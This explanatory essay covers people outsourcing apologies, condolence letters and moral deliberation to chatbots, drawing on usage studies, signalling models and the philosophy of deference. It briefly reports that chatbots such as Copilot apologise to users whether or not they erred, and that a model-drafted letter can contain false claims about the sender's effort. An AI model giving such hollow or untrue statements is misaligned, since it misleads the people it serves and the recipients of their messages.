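# Outsourcing apologies, condolences and moral deliberation to language models

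## What people hand over, and what apologies and condolences are for

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that have learned from a vast body of text to answer written requests with new text. People use them to write code and finish coursework, and some also ask them for help with an apology, a condolence letter or a moral question. Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for messages between people that software has changed, extended or written on the sender's behalf. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University and two colleagues at Cornell set out the idea in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when the usual example was an email program that suggested replies.

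Suppose a woman skips an old friend's fortieth birthday and says she is ill, and the friend later sees a photograph of her at another party. The woman tells a chatbot that she missed the birthday and lied about why, and that the friend knows. She asks it to write an apology, and it produces four warm paragraphs, which she sends unchanged.

She has handed over the wording and much of the judgment about what she owes, including whether the lie hurt more than the absence and whether an explanation would help or sound like an excuse. Writing any four-paragraph apology means settling those questions, and she did not settle them herself. She kept the act itself, since she read the text and pressed send. An assistant with access to her messages could have taken that over too, by answering the friend directly.

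Someone may know exactly what to admit and want help only with the wording. Someone else may ask a chatbot whether they owe an apology at all, accept the answer, and then write every word themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, describes a hypothetical person who values a local forest but has no time, and so asks a model to draft a public comment against clearing it. The person's view of the forest is their own, but the comment sent in their name may not express it.

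People borrowed other people's words long before writing software existed. *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), an article on Hancock's work from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), compares the software to Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters to Roxane for a man who can barely put a sentence together. Hancock worried partly that a company's writing assistant may have its owner's interests built into it, and that it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes.

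### What the two kinds of message do

Someone who apologizes names the wrong, accepts responsibility for it, expresses remorse and offers some repair. A message that leaves out one of these parts tends to stop being an apology. "I'm sorry you were upset" expresses regret without admitting any wrong. A long explanation about a muddled diary acknowledges the missed party but excuses it, and in the birthday case it would also leave out the lie.

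Writing "I apologise" is an act of apology, much as writing "I promise" is a promise, so the words commit the sender no matter who composed them. If a chatbot drafts an apology that offers dinner on Saturday, the woman who sends it owes her friend that dinner, even if she skimmed the line. But if the draft also says how bad she feels, sending it doesn't make that true. People disagree about whether the effort of finding the words is part of the evidence for remorse.

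A condolence shows that the sender has noticed the death and cares. Unlike an apology, it has no wrong to name or repair, and it carries little information, since the bereaved already know who has died. A good one often mentions a particular detail, such as a remembered kindness or the way the dead man told a story. But stock phrases are also acceptable, as the trade in printed sympathy cards shows, whereas they rarely are in an apology for a specific lie. A condolence could be easier to delegate than an apology because nobody expects originality, but it could equally be harder because there is not much left in it without the sender's personal attention.

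Apologies and condolences are socio-relational tasks, meaning that their purpose is to start, maintain or repair a relationship. Asking a chatbot a moral question isn't always such a task, since the person may go on to send a message, do something else, or only change their opinion.

### Judgment and control

Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, grades these uses by how much judgment the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps. This means looking at the concrete prompt and the workflow around it, whereas the usual approach sorts applications of language models by sector or type of task. Epistemic control is control over the body of knowledge that the model draws on when it processes the prompt. A teacher who supplies the marking scheme and the essay has more of it than one who supplies the essay alone and asks for a grade.

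Mühlhoff's case studies, automated grading and the termination of contracts by a public administration, are very different from a letter to a friend, but the two scales apply well enough. In assisted drafting, the sender decides what to say and a model helps with the wording. The sender delegates little judgment and supplies the facts, the admission and the offer. In full delegation, the sender describes the situation and sends the text the model produces, or lets the model make the choice, and so delegates almost all the judgment. The sender also has less control, because the model fills the gaps in a two-line description from whatever its training data contain about friendship and lying, which the sender cannot inspect.

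Mühlhoff calls prompts "delegation artifacts" because they record who did which part of the thinking. The prompts "Make my second paragraph less stiff" and "write an apology to my friend" may produce equally polished letters. The friend never sees the prompt, which is the only place that shows how much of the thinking the sender delegated.

He argues that use is defensible only if it remains tool use. The user must keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and answer for it. If those conditions fail, delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication. A rough test for the birthday letter would be whether the woman could tell her friend why it dwells on the absence and passes quickly over the lie. The classification applies to single uses. Whether years of use lead to moral deskilling, a decline in a person's ability to judge,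 is a separate question that needs a different kind of evidence.

### How common the practice is

The large usage studies count broader categories rather than apologies or condolences, and their figures depend heavily on how each study defines those categories.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, finds that personal use, excluding work and coursework, makes up between 55.0% (Nigeria) and 63.7% (Brazil) of conversations. Health and wellness is the most common personal topic in all four countries. The ranking of other topics varies by country, with religious questions prominent in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil.

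Relationships account for a much smaller share of messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which summarises a study of ChatGPT messages, puts relationships and personal reflection together at 1.9% of the total. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still close to 50 million.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning personal exchanges that people began out of an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were for interpersonal advice or coaching. The analysts had first removed conversations about producing content, because they saw Claude as a tool in those conversations rather than a conversational partner. This step could easily have removed requests for a finished condolence letter along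 with those for blog posts, so the figure is better evidence of how often people seek advice than of how often they ask for drafts.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do. These made up about 6% of some 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. Relationships accounted for 12% of these guidance conversations, or roughly 0.7% of the total. Ethics was one of nine categories but not among the four largest, which together made up 76%. The two Anthropic figures don't show a doubling, because the later count includes questions about health, jobs and debt whether or not the user was distressed.

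Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring delegation. They had Claude models screen and grade 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The models used three four-step scales, each running from none to severe, for handing over moral judgment, handing over value-laden actions, and distortion of beliefs. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were severe on the judgment scale, meaning that the user systematically outsourced moral judgment. The rate of severe cases on the action scale was in the same range. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% were at least moderate on one of the three scales.

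When people handed over actions, the most common pattern was the complete script, a ready-made message that the user appeared to send unchanged. The most common subject was personal relationships. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back to the chat with regrets. "It wasn't me" is one of the illustrative phrases in the summary.

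Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for such realised harm as a probable lower bound, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. Grading errors could also make the figure too high. The grader's ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale, and a few mistakes could substantially change a rate of about two conversations in ten thousand. The written summaries also need caution, because Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the model-written descriptions from its analysis tool sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems.

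### Consulting or delegating

A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may treat the answer as one opinion among several, or do what it recommends. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases where a user brings an AI-generated recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than they would otherwise have given it. They argue that nobody yet knows how widespread delegation in this sense is. Most studies measure whether people intend or are willing to use these systems, or whether they report having used them, and few observe people relying on the output when making decisions with real consequences.

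Categories in the usage data can resemble this distinction without matching it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts ChatGPT messages into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants an output or a task performed) and expressing. A request for a letter counts as doing even if the sender then rewrites every line, and "Should I tell her I lied?" would presumably count as asking even if the user simply follows the advice. Press coverage blurs the distinction further. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reported that more than half of a large sample of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, but the sample included Claude Code, a programming product, and the figure does not separate out moral or personal matters.

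Transcripts also end too early to show how the conversations affected people. Anthropic's guidance study found that 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals, but it could not determine whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or what people did next. The evidence on those questions is mostly testimony. *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), a TIME article, describes people who draft apologies and breakup texts with chatbots. It quotes a psychiatrist whose patients and contacts include socially anxious people who finally asked someone out and others who feel like strangers in their own relationships. A physician in the same article says that the field has not yet measured the effects.

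One small study of real messages, *From Text to Self* (Fu, Foell and colleagues, 2024), collected 274 diary entries from 14 people, each with the participant's original text, the prompt, the model's output and the version they sent. Participants said the tools gave them confidence and more exact words, but complained of padding and excessive emotion. They found the help more suitable in formal relationships than in informal ones, and more useful when the stakes were high. For an apology to a close friend, which is both high-stakes and informal, those preferences conflict. The researchers had asked participants to use the tools and to start from a draft of their own, so the diaries describe assisted drafting and don't show how often people delegate fully. The software dates from 2023, and the complaints about style may be more outdated than the unease about using it with friends.

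### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on how recipients react comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short imagined situation and say how they would judge it or what they would do. In a typical design, every participant would read the same apology from a friend. Researchers would tell a random half that the friend wrote it alone and the other half that ChatGPT wrote it, then ask everyone to rate its sincerity from 1 to 7. Because the apology is identical and the groups are random, a reliable difference between their average ratings must come from what people were told about its origin.

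That control makes vignettes less realistic. The participant has lost nothing and has no twenty-year friendship to weigh against one bad letter. The experimenter also discloses the use of AI, which a real sender may never do. Vignettes are good evidence that a piece of information changes a judgment, but weaker evidence of how much it would change a judgment between people who know each other.

Many researchers preregister such studies. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan with a public registry, stating their hypotheses, the number of participants and the analysis they will run. A team that measured sincerity, warmth, trust and forgiveness could still report only the measures that came out well, but readers could check the report against the plan and see what was left out. Preregistration doesn't make the imagined situation more lifelike.

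The size of a difference matters as much as its existence, and raw points are hard to compare when one study uses a 7-point scale and another a 100-point one. Cohen's *d* solves this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

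"Pooled" means the calculation combines the spread of the two groups. Suppose readers rate the friend's own apology 5.2 on average and the ChatGPT version 4.5, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.4. Then *d* is 0.7 divided by 1.4, or 0.5. As a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random reader of the friend's own apology would rate it above a random reader of the ChatGPT version about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 0.8 the figure is about 71%, so even a "large" effect leaves many readers who go against the trend. Statistical significance means only that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size. With some 3,000 readers in each group, a *d* of 0.05 can pass the usual test, even though it is far too small for anyone to notice in life.

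## Two views on getting help with an apology or a condolence

The woman who lied about the birthday sent her friend four warm paragraphs that a chatbot wrote. People disagree about whether a clumsier letter in the woman's own words would have given the friend more. Critics think it would have, because the work of composing an apology is part of the evidence that the writer is sorry and can also change the writer. Defenders see a chatbot as another aid to expression, like a sympathy card or a friend who reads the draft, and think the letter is sincere if the woman means it.

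### The work as evidence

The critics' main argument relies on costly signalling, a theory that biologists and economists use to explain why anyone believes a signal that a liar could also send. A costly signal is believable evidence of a feeling or trait because sending it would be too burdensome for someone who lacks that feeling or trait. Saying "I'm sorry" takes almost no effort. An offender who plans to repeat the offence can say it as easily as one who regrets it, so a victim who forgives because of the words alone may soon be wronged again.

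Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, built a formal model of this problem. A sincere offender values the relationship and did the harm by accident, or regrets it. An exploiter would do it again. Each knows which they are, and the victim does not. Let $b_e$ be what the offender gained from the wrong, $b_c$ the benefit of one later round of cooperation, $w$ the probability that the relationship continues after each round, and $a$ the cost of the apology. Only the sincere offender will apologise if

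$$b_e < a < b_c \cdot \frac{w}{1-w}$$

The fraction is the expected number of future rounds, which is nine if $w$ is 0.9, so the right-hand side is the value of the friendship to someone who intends to keep it. A sincere offender will accept any cost below that value. An exploiter won't apologize if the cost $a$ exceeds $b_e$, the gain from the wrong. In the model, the cost can take any form, so a wasted afternoon works as well as a painful letter.

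Three small experiments with Japanese students then tested whether victims notice cost. In the first, 60 students imagined that a friend had kept their electronic dictionary for a week. Those whose friend apologised and also bought them lunch found the apology more sincere (*d* = 0.88). The free lunch might just have put them in a good mood, so the second experiment used costs that didn't benefit the victim, such as a friend cancelling a flight and buying a new ticket in order to apologise sooner. The effect was at least as large (*d* = 1.04).

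The third experiment comes closest to testing how people react to borrowed words. In it, 42 students were each told that an unseen partner, who did not exist, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left them 200. Each then received a handwritten note with the same text, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed the partner had copied out a ready-made message for free, and the others believed the partner had paid 500 yen to compose one. Students found the paid message more sincere (*d* = 1.11), and only 1 of the 21 who received it chose to send a complaint, against 7 of the 21 who received the free one. Critics could take this as evidence that people discount borrowed words, but the two messages differed in both fee and authorship. The fee may well explain most of the difference, since the sheet announced it in red ink.

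Two follow-ups help show when an offender's expense or inconvenience makes an apology seem more sincere. In one, a partner had wronged two people and paid to apologise to only one of them. Participants who got the free apology rated its sincerity 3.45 on average, against 4.56 among those who got the paid one. In the other, an offender who waited an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise scored 4.67, while one whom a train accident had stranded for an hour scored 3.41, no better than an offender who suffered no inconvenience (3.83). Expense or inconvenience seems to help when the offender chooses it for that particular victim. This complicates the case for letters that are hard to write, since people can struggle over a letter either because they are sorry or because they write badly.

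### What cheap writing does to the signal

An example with invented numbers shows how a language model could undo a signal of this kind. Suppose forgiveness is worth 10 to any offender. The burden of writing a proper letter of apology is 4 for a remorseful offender, mostly in time and embarrassment. It is 14 for an unremorseful one, because he has to imagine a hurt that doesn't interest him and admit a fault he doesn't believe in. A model then reduces the burden to 1 for both.

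| Offender | Writing alone | Writing with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | 10 − 4 = 6, so writes | 10 − 1 = 9, so writes |
| Unremorseful | 10 − 14 = −4, so stays silent | 10 − 1 = 9, so writes |

A reader who understands all this can work out how confident to be that a letter comes from someone remorseful. If $p$ is the share of offenders who are remorseful, and $r$ and $u$ are the shares of remorseful and unremorseful offenders who write, then

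$$P(\text{remorse} \mid \text{letter}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,u}$$

With equal numbers of each, $p$ is 0.5. Before the language model is available, $r$ is 1 and $u$ is 0, so the reader's confidence is 1. Afterwards both are 1 and her confidence falls to 0.5, which is $p$, the same as before she opened the letter. The problem doesn't correct itself, because if she now forgives only half the people who write, a letter is worth 5 on average, well above its cost of 1, and everyone goes on writing.

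The drop is smaller where remorse is common. If nine offenders in ten are sorry, her confidence falls only from 1 to 0.9. Ohtsubo and Watanabe accept that words that require little sacrifice can be honest between relatives or close friends, whose interests largely coincide. They also discuss a rival model by the economist B. Ho, in which apologies that require no sacrifice stay honest because victims punish false ones. They doubt this works for apologies, since a victim who says "do that again and I'll punish you" is declining to punish at that moment.

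*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) distinguishes AI that makes apologizing equally easy for both offenders from AI that only halves the effort. In the example, halving lowers the effort to 2 units for the remorseful offender and 7 for the unremorseful one, so both will write. But readers could come to expect an apology that takes twice the work, which would bring the figures back to 4 and 14 and make the apology a sign of remorse again. If the effort is equal, asking for more doesn't help, because a letter ten times as long takes each offender 10 units. The damage therefore depends on whether a model saves the unremorseful writer a larger share of the effort than it saves the remorseful one. Under full delegation it plausibly does, since the offender never has to picture the harm. In assisted drafting he still has to do the hardest part himself, which is supplying the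 admission.

Their wider concept is the mental proof, an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind that nobody else can observe. People rely on mental proofs in hiring and dating as well as in apologies. One kind is costly signalling. Another is a proof of knowledge, in which someone shows that they know something by doing what only a person who knows it could do. A sincere apology can use both. If the woman wrote that her lie was worse than her absence, because her friend had spent the evening worried about her health, the friend would learn that she had considered the evening from the friend's point of view. Once a chatbot can produce that sentence from a two-line description, the sentence no longer proves that she did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make this argument about low-trust settings, where nobody can easily enforce honesty. An old friendship is not usually such a setting,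 though it may be for a while after a lie.

### Facing the wrong

Critics also argue that composing an apology makes the offender face what they did, and that an offender who has a chatbot write it misses this even if the friend never finds out.

The philosopher Nick Smith's account of the "categorical apology", the weightiest kind, shows how much an apologiser may have to face. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, lists its twelve features, which go well beyond the admission, remorse and offer of repair in an ordinary apology. The apologiser also names each serious harm without hiding it behind a smaller one, identifies the principle they broke and recognises that the victim shares it. They promise to reform, and they keep the promise. Smith intends this as an ideal to measure apologies against, and ordinary apologies fall short of it. But even someone who sits down to write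 an excuse may see that it is weak once it is on paper, while someone who types "write an apology to my friend" can skip all of this reflection.

Defenders can reply that the thinking may come before the writing, or during it with the chatbot's help. One participant in the diary study by Fu and colleagues said that the AI's additions could prompt a person to think of more questions worth asking. A chatbot that asked the woman whether her friend had worried about her would be prompting the kind of thinking the critics want. Plenty of people also write "sorry if I upset you" by hand without facing what they did. The experiments on costly apologies can't be used to settle this dispute, because they measured only how victims reacted.

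### One more aid to expression

People have long used other people's words for personal messages. In 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a manual of model letters meant, according to its title page, to teach readers "how to think and act justly and prudently" as well as how to write. Heads of government read out condolences that speechwriters wrote, and the bereaved still take them as the government's own.

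Greeting cards are the closest parallel. In *When Is Emotion “Real”?*, an essay on a sociology blog, Radu points out that Americans buy billions of them a year and that few people question whether a sympathy card counts, even though a stranger at a card company wrote the verse. Cards were once a new technology too. According to Radu, societies decide what a form of communication means and have not yet settled what an AI-written condolence means. For now it may suggest convenience or detachment, but that could change. People have similarly worked out that a text message is fine for a quick update but, for some of them, unacceptable for a breakup.

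If a chatbot is just another helper, people should judge its help much as they judge human help. In *What if I Use Help for This?*, Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 Americans how inappropriate it would be for a close friend to get help with various activities from an online community such as Reddit or from an AI system. Activities rated more inappropriate with human help also tended to be rated more inappropriate with AI help, with a correlation of 0.81 out of a possible 1 across 25 activities. On a scale from 1 to 7, a birthday card scored 5.09 with human help and 5.14 with AI. A supportive message to a friend in need, the nearest item to a condolence, scored 4.53 with human help and 5.34 with AI, but only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so that gap could easily be noise.

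This result only partly supports the defenders, because people judged the two kinds of help alike but disapproved of both for these messages. The more they thought an activity called for sincere effort, the less they liked outside help of either kind. Help from strangers on Reddit is also harder to defend than a friend's suggestion to cut a paragraph, or a verse that everyone knows came from a shop.

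A stronger argument for defenders is that judging sincerity by the effort of writing serves some people badly. The gain in confidence that Fu and colleagues' participants reported was particularly clear among those who spoke English as a second language. One person used ChatGPT to write while in distress, and thought the message would otherwise have been delayed by about two days. Radu suggests that AI could help people who might otherwise say nothing. In the invented example, a remorseful person for whom writing takes 12 units of effort stays silent, and her friend takes the silence for indifference. A laborious letter is evidence of fluency, schooling and free time as well as remorse. Wojtowicz and DeDeo themselves concede that the loss of a signal can help some people.

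### Meaning words that someone else wrote

Defenders also say the sender's sincerity is what counts, and the philosophy of apology gives them some support. Magnus and colleagues discuss the apologies chatbots make to their own users. When a user complained that a wrong answer had cost them $130, Microsoft's Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right. Magnus and colleagues argue that this was no more a real apology than the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold.

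Their reasons concern what an apology is. Apologising is an act, which the philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative. Jeffrey Helmreich holds that an offender can't apologise just by asserting facts to the victim. The speaker needs first-person attitudes, which a model doesn't get from training on other people's first-person sentences. An apology also relates one person to another. Stephen Darwall calls the attitude behind it second-personal, and Pamela Hieronymi thinks that a victim who accepts an apology in some way ratifies the offender's change of heart. A chatbot has had no change of heart to ratify. It will often apologise to users who complain, whether or not it made a mistake, and if it does better next time, that is not because it resolved to.

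None of this applies to the woman with the birthday letter. She did the wrong, she can regret it, and she can keep a promise to act differently next time. Magnus and colleagues say a human could use the same words in a sincere apology. On their account, who takes responsibility for the words matters much more than who wrote them.

But pressing send isn't enough to stand behind the words. Smith's list also requires that people who apologise are not merely saying what someone told them to say. Magnus and colleagues consider extending Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, speech produced with indifference to the truth, to apologies made with indifference to what happened. A sender who skims four paragraphs without checking that they describe the wrong she did comes close to that. "She means it" is a defence only if she has read every line and would put her name to each one separately. Many people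 who delegate the whole message probably don't meet that condition.

### The card and the prompt

Sending a signed card takes some effort, while a prompt can take 20 seconds. The sender of a card remembers the death, goes to a shop, picks a card, signs it and posts it. Radu notes that many people buy blank cards so that they can write their own memories inside, and that a handwritten note can stand for time and attention even when the message is plain.

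Still, effort can't be the whole difference between a store-bought card and a chatbot letter, because the letter sometimes takes more. Adding a card to the weekly groceries takes a minute and a few dollars, while one of Fu and colleagues' participants described going through five or six rounds with the software before a message was right.

The recipient of a greeting card can see roughly how much the sender did. She knows that a company wrote the verse and the sender wrote the two lines in blue ink, and she gives credit accordingly. A chatbot letter looks like an evening's work even if it took a moment. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, list three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, people can verify it, and it requires some sacrifice. They argue that generative AI weakens all three in written messages. People already faked letters with templates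 and ghostwriters, but Zhu and Molnar think those fakes were easier to catch. A printed verse isn't a fake of this kind, because nobody passes it off as their own. The greeting-card comparison therefore works best for chatbot messages whose origin is plain to the reader, and critics rarely worry about those.

### Putting the evidence back

If a letter is no longer good evidence of remorse or care, the sender can show them in other ways. When a condolence recalls how the dead man lent his van to half the street, that memory must have come from someone who knew him, even if software arranged the sentence. Such a detail shows little about the sender's effort, and it will become weaker evidence that the sender knew him as assistants gain access to people's old messages and photographs. A visit is harder to fake because the sender has to be there and give up an afternoon.

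For apologies, the obvious candidate is reparation, a concrete act that repairs some of the harm. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues compared reparation with apology in three studies of 100 people each. Participants read stories in which a high-status person, such as a politician or a chief executive, said or did something discriminatory and then apologised, made amends, did both or did neither. In the first study, the average quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 were 0.9 for neither, 2.2 for an apology alone, 2.7 for reparation alone and 3.1 for both. Overall, reparation added 1.30 points and apology 0.87.

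The quality score favours reparation, however, because it includes ratings of how much money the response cost the offender. The later studies scored the offender's apparent intentions separately, with questions about sincerity and remorse, and found similar effects for reparation and apology. Reparation added 1.11 points and apology 1.00 in the second study, compared with 1.20 and 1.38 in the third. In stories about a close relationship, reparation without an apology scored 3.1 for intentions, against 3.3 for an apology alone and 1.0 for neither. Dinner on Saturday might therefore convey nearly as much of the woman's remorse as a letter her friend fully believed. The participants, though, were judging the way powerful strangers treated other people, and had no injury of their own to forgive.

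A convincing signal may also fail to win forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi's *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness* reports the result in its title, but it did not replicate an earlier pattern in which cost raised sincerity but not forgiveness when the harm was unintentional. If written words stop counting and only visits and money do, apologizing also becomes unfairly harder for people who are poor, ill or far away, including some whom the chatbot helped to write.

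### Signing what one did not write

Whether the signature deceives anyone depends on what the reader assumes. Readers don't assume that the sender of a greeting card wrote the verse, or that a president wrote the whole speech. But most assume that a friend who sends a personal letter wrote it herself. If she didn't, and she knows that the reader assumes she did and would mind learning otherwise, she takes credit she hasn't earned by keeping quiet.

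Defenders of undisclosed help answer that people don't mention using a spellchecker or having a sister fix a paragraph, and that the sender is saying only "I did this and I'm sorry", which is true. That argument applies to a good deal of assisted drafting, but a chatbot can easily produce a line like "I've been trying for days to find the words", which is a lie if the sender spent a minute on the prompt.

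Senders are divided over the practice. One of Fu and colleagues' participants called it cheating, while another had expected it to feel inauthentic but changed his mind after a week because he was still the one crafting the text. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication* that language models now draft and advise without clearly marking when a person has delegated communication to them. A sender can make this clear in one sentence, but experiments have found that readers think less of an apology once they know about the help, and that they seldom suspect it if nobody raises the possibility.

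### Questions of fact

In *The Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) found some legitimate concerns about using personal AI assistants, but no decisive objections. How serious these concerns are for apologies and condolences depends largely on facts about senders and readers.

The signalling argument depends on unremorseful people using the tools. If nearly all the extra letters come from people who are sorry and used to stay silent, $r$ rises, $u$ stays near zero, and the reader's confidence hardly changes. The argument also depends on readers knowing that people use the tools. A friend who has never thought about chatbots will still treat the letter as proof of remorse. With the invented numbers, she would be wrong half the time, and the harm would be misplaced trust rather than lost trust.

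Critics should also expect readers to think less of the same words once the sender admits to having had help, and to object more to a letter the chatbot wrote in full than to one where it only corrected the grammar. Defenders should expect a human ghostwriter to do about as much damage as a chatbot, and the damage to shrink as people get used to the practice. Condolences may differ from apologies. Few people have much to gain by faking sympathy, so the bereaved have less reason to watch for people trying to exploit them, but they may still want to know that somebody stopped to think about them.

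It is harder to find out whether writing an apology teaches the offender anything, because researchers would have to follow up with the senders. They could ask some offenders to write their own letters and others to have a chatbot write them, then ask both groups a month later what they had done wrong.

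## Two views on taking moral questions to a machine

The woman with the birthday letter had already decided to apologise when she opened the chatbot, but other people open one to find out what they should do. Suppose Ruth sees her friend Anna's husband, Paul, kissing a stranger outside a hotel. She could ask a chatbot how to tell Anna, or whether to tell her at all.

Philosophers were arguing about the second kind of request before software could answer it well. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. He is happy to depend on his phone to get around New York but thinks something is wrong with depending on it to learn whether eating a steak is morally acceptable. Some critics fear that users would slowly lose the ability to judge for themselves, and others think something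 is missing even when a user relies on the app just once and gets a correct answer. Defenders point out that people often judge badly without help and that others suffer as a result.

### How moral skill could decline

Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally, weigh it, decide and act on the decision. In the best-known argument that machines could wear down this skill, Vallor (2013) warned in *The Future of Military Virtue* that automated weapons could cause a "moral deskilling" of the armed forces. She has since extended the argument to civilian technology.

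Vallor begins with practice. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by following someone who is already honest. In time they learn much more than a rule against lying, including whom to tell the truth to, when, how and how much of it. Ruth's problem is almost entirely one of making these judgments. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, finds virtue compared to skill in many ancient Greek discussions. Skill isn't the whole of virtue, since someone may know how to break bad news kindly and not bother. But Vallor holds that a person without the skill will fail even with the best intentions.

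Delegating decisions to a machine removes practice in making them. An officer may supervise dozens of armed drones and have only a fraction of a second to veto a strike. Approving or vetoing a strike that quickly exercises far less judgment than choosing whom to fire at.

The last step in Vallor's argument is that nothing else supplies the missing practice. Textbooks on the ethics of war don't make anyone skilful, and she doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight. Supervision doesn't help either, because people must make many similar decisions themselves before they are fit to overrule one.

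All three steps are factual claims, and Vallor herself calls deskilling "an empirical question" that depends on how people use the technology. The first is plausible, but moral practice often lacks the feedback that makes practice work elsewhere. A chess player soon learns that a move was bad, while Ruth may never learn whether Anna would rather not have known. The second fits Ruth less well than the officer. She has days to think, and in the same week she will make dozens of small moral choices, such as whether to repeat a story about a colleague, without consulting anything. The third is the weakest outside the army, because family quarrels and friendships give people constant practice, unless they take those to the chatbot too. Evidence on whether moral skill declines this way is thin and mostly indirect.

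Vallor also relies on the value judgment that the loss would be bad even if machines made better decisions than people do, just as many people would regret a world in which nobody could make beautiful objects by hand, however good the factory versions were. Someone who cares only about how things turn out for Anna can reject that judgment.

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. If Ruth is sixty, she has decades of practice and might only get rusty. A fourteen-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may never build the skill, and nobody would see a decline because there would be no earlier performance to compare against. Researchers could look for rustiness by testing the same adults twice. To find out whether young people fail to learn, they would have to follow heavy and light users for years as they grow up. Vallor's worry about supervisors is mainly about failing to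 acquire the skill. The first supervisors of automated weapons bring judgment from years of doing the work themselves, but their successors would not have that experience.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputes her focus on individuals. He thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping people from developing the right traits. A civilian parallel might be a school that stops training staff to talk pupils through their quarrels because the pupils already ask a chatbot. The school would then be worse at helping pupils with quarrels, even if each teacher were as wise as before.

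### The right answer without the reasons

Now suppose the chatbot simply tells Ruth to tell Anna, and it is right. If Ruth believes it only because the chatbot said so, this is moral deference. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that a person can gain knowledge this way but argues that they don't gain moral understanding, which consists of abilities. Someone who understands why Anna should know can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in a similar case.

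Ruth needs that last ability a month later, when she learns that another friend's husband has been gambling with their savings. She can't tell from the old verdict whether Anna had a right to know because the secret concerned her marriage, because it put her at risk, or because she would have wanted to hear it. If Ruth turns the verdict into a rule that friends tell each other everything, she may pass on something cruel and useless. Hills thinks people develop these abilities through practice and usually can't get them from an adviser's assertions, so her argument and Vallor's support each other.

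People readily defer to experts about medicine and bridges, so moral realists, who believe that moral questions have objectively right answers, have to explain why deferring about morality seems odd. The philosopher Sarah McGrath raised this puzzle in 2011. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference seems odd because the adviser is usually a peer, someone no better placed to know than the person asking. If so, it should stop seeming odd once a machine is plainly the better judge. Howell thinks it would still seem odd even with an app that everyone knew to be reliable. The disagreement matters more as models improve, because on the first view better models would eventually remove the objection to deferring to them.

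Howell also thinks that understanding is not all that matters. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but can't explain herself and leaves the theory to others. She lacks most of the abilities on Hills's list, yet something about her is plainly admirable. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic judgments from the app. He can justify everything that follows from them but still seems the lesser moral agent. Howell concludes that a borrowed belief tends to be disconnected from a person's feelings and motives, whereas in a good person they belong together. Hills replies that the belief may come to fit with the rest later, and that a true belief is a reasonable place to start. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's list for also leaving out the importance of first-hand experience.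 A friend whose own partner once cheated on her may grasp something about Anna's position that no explanation would have given her.

None of these critics thinks deference is always wrong. Children have to defer. Hills also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at spotting it. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women around him, even when he can't see their reasons. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, adds that even if testimony is less than ideal, people wouldn't necessarily do better to ignore it.

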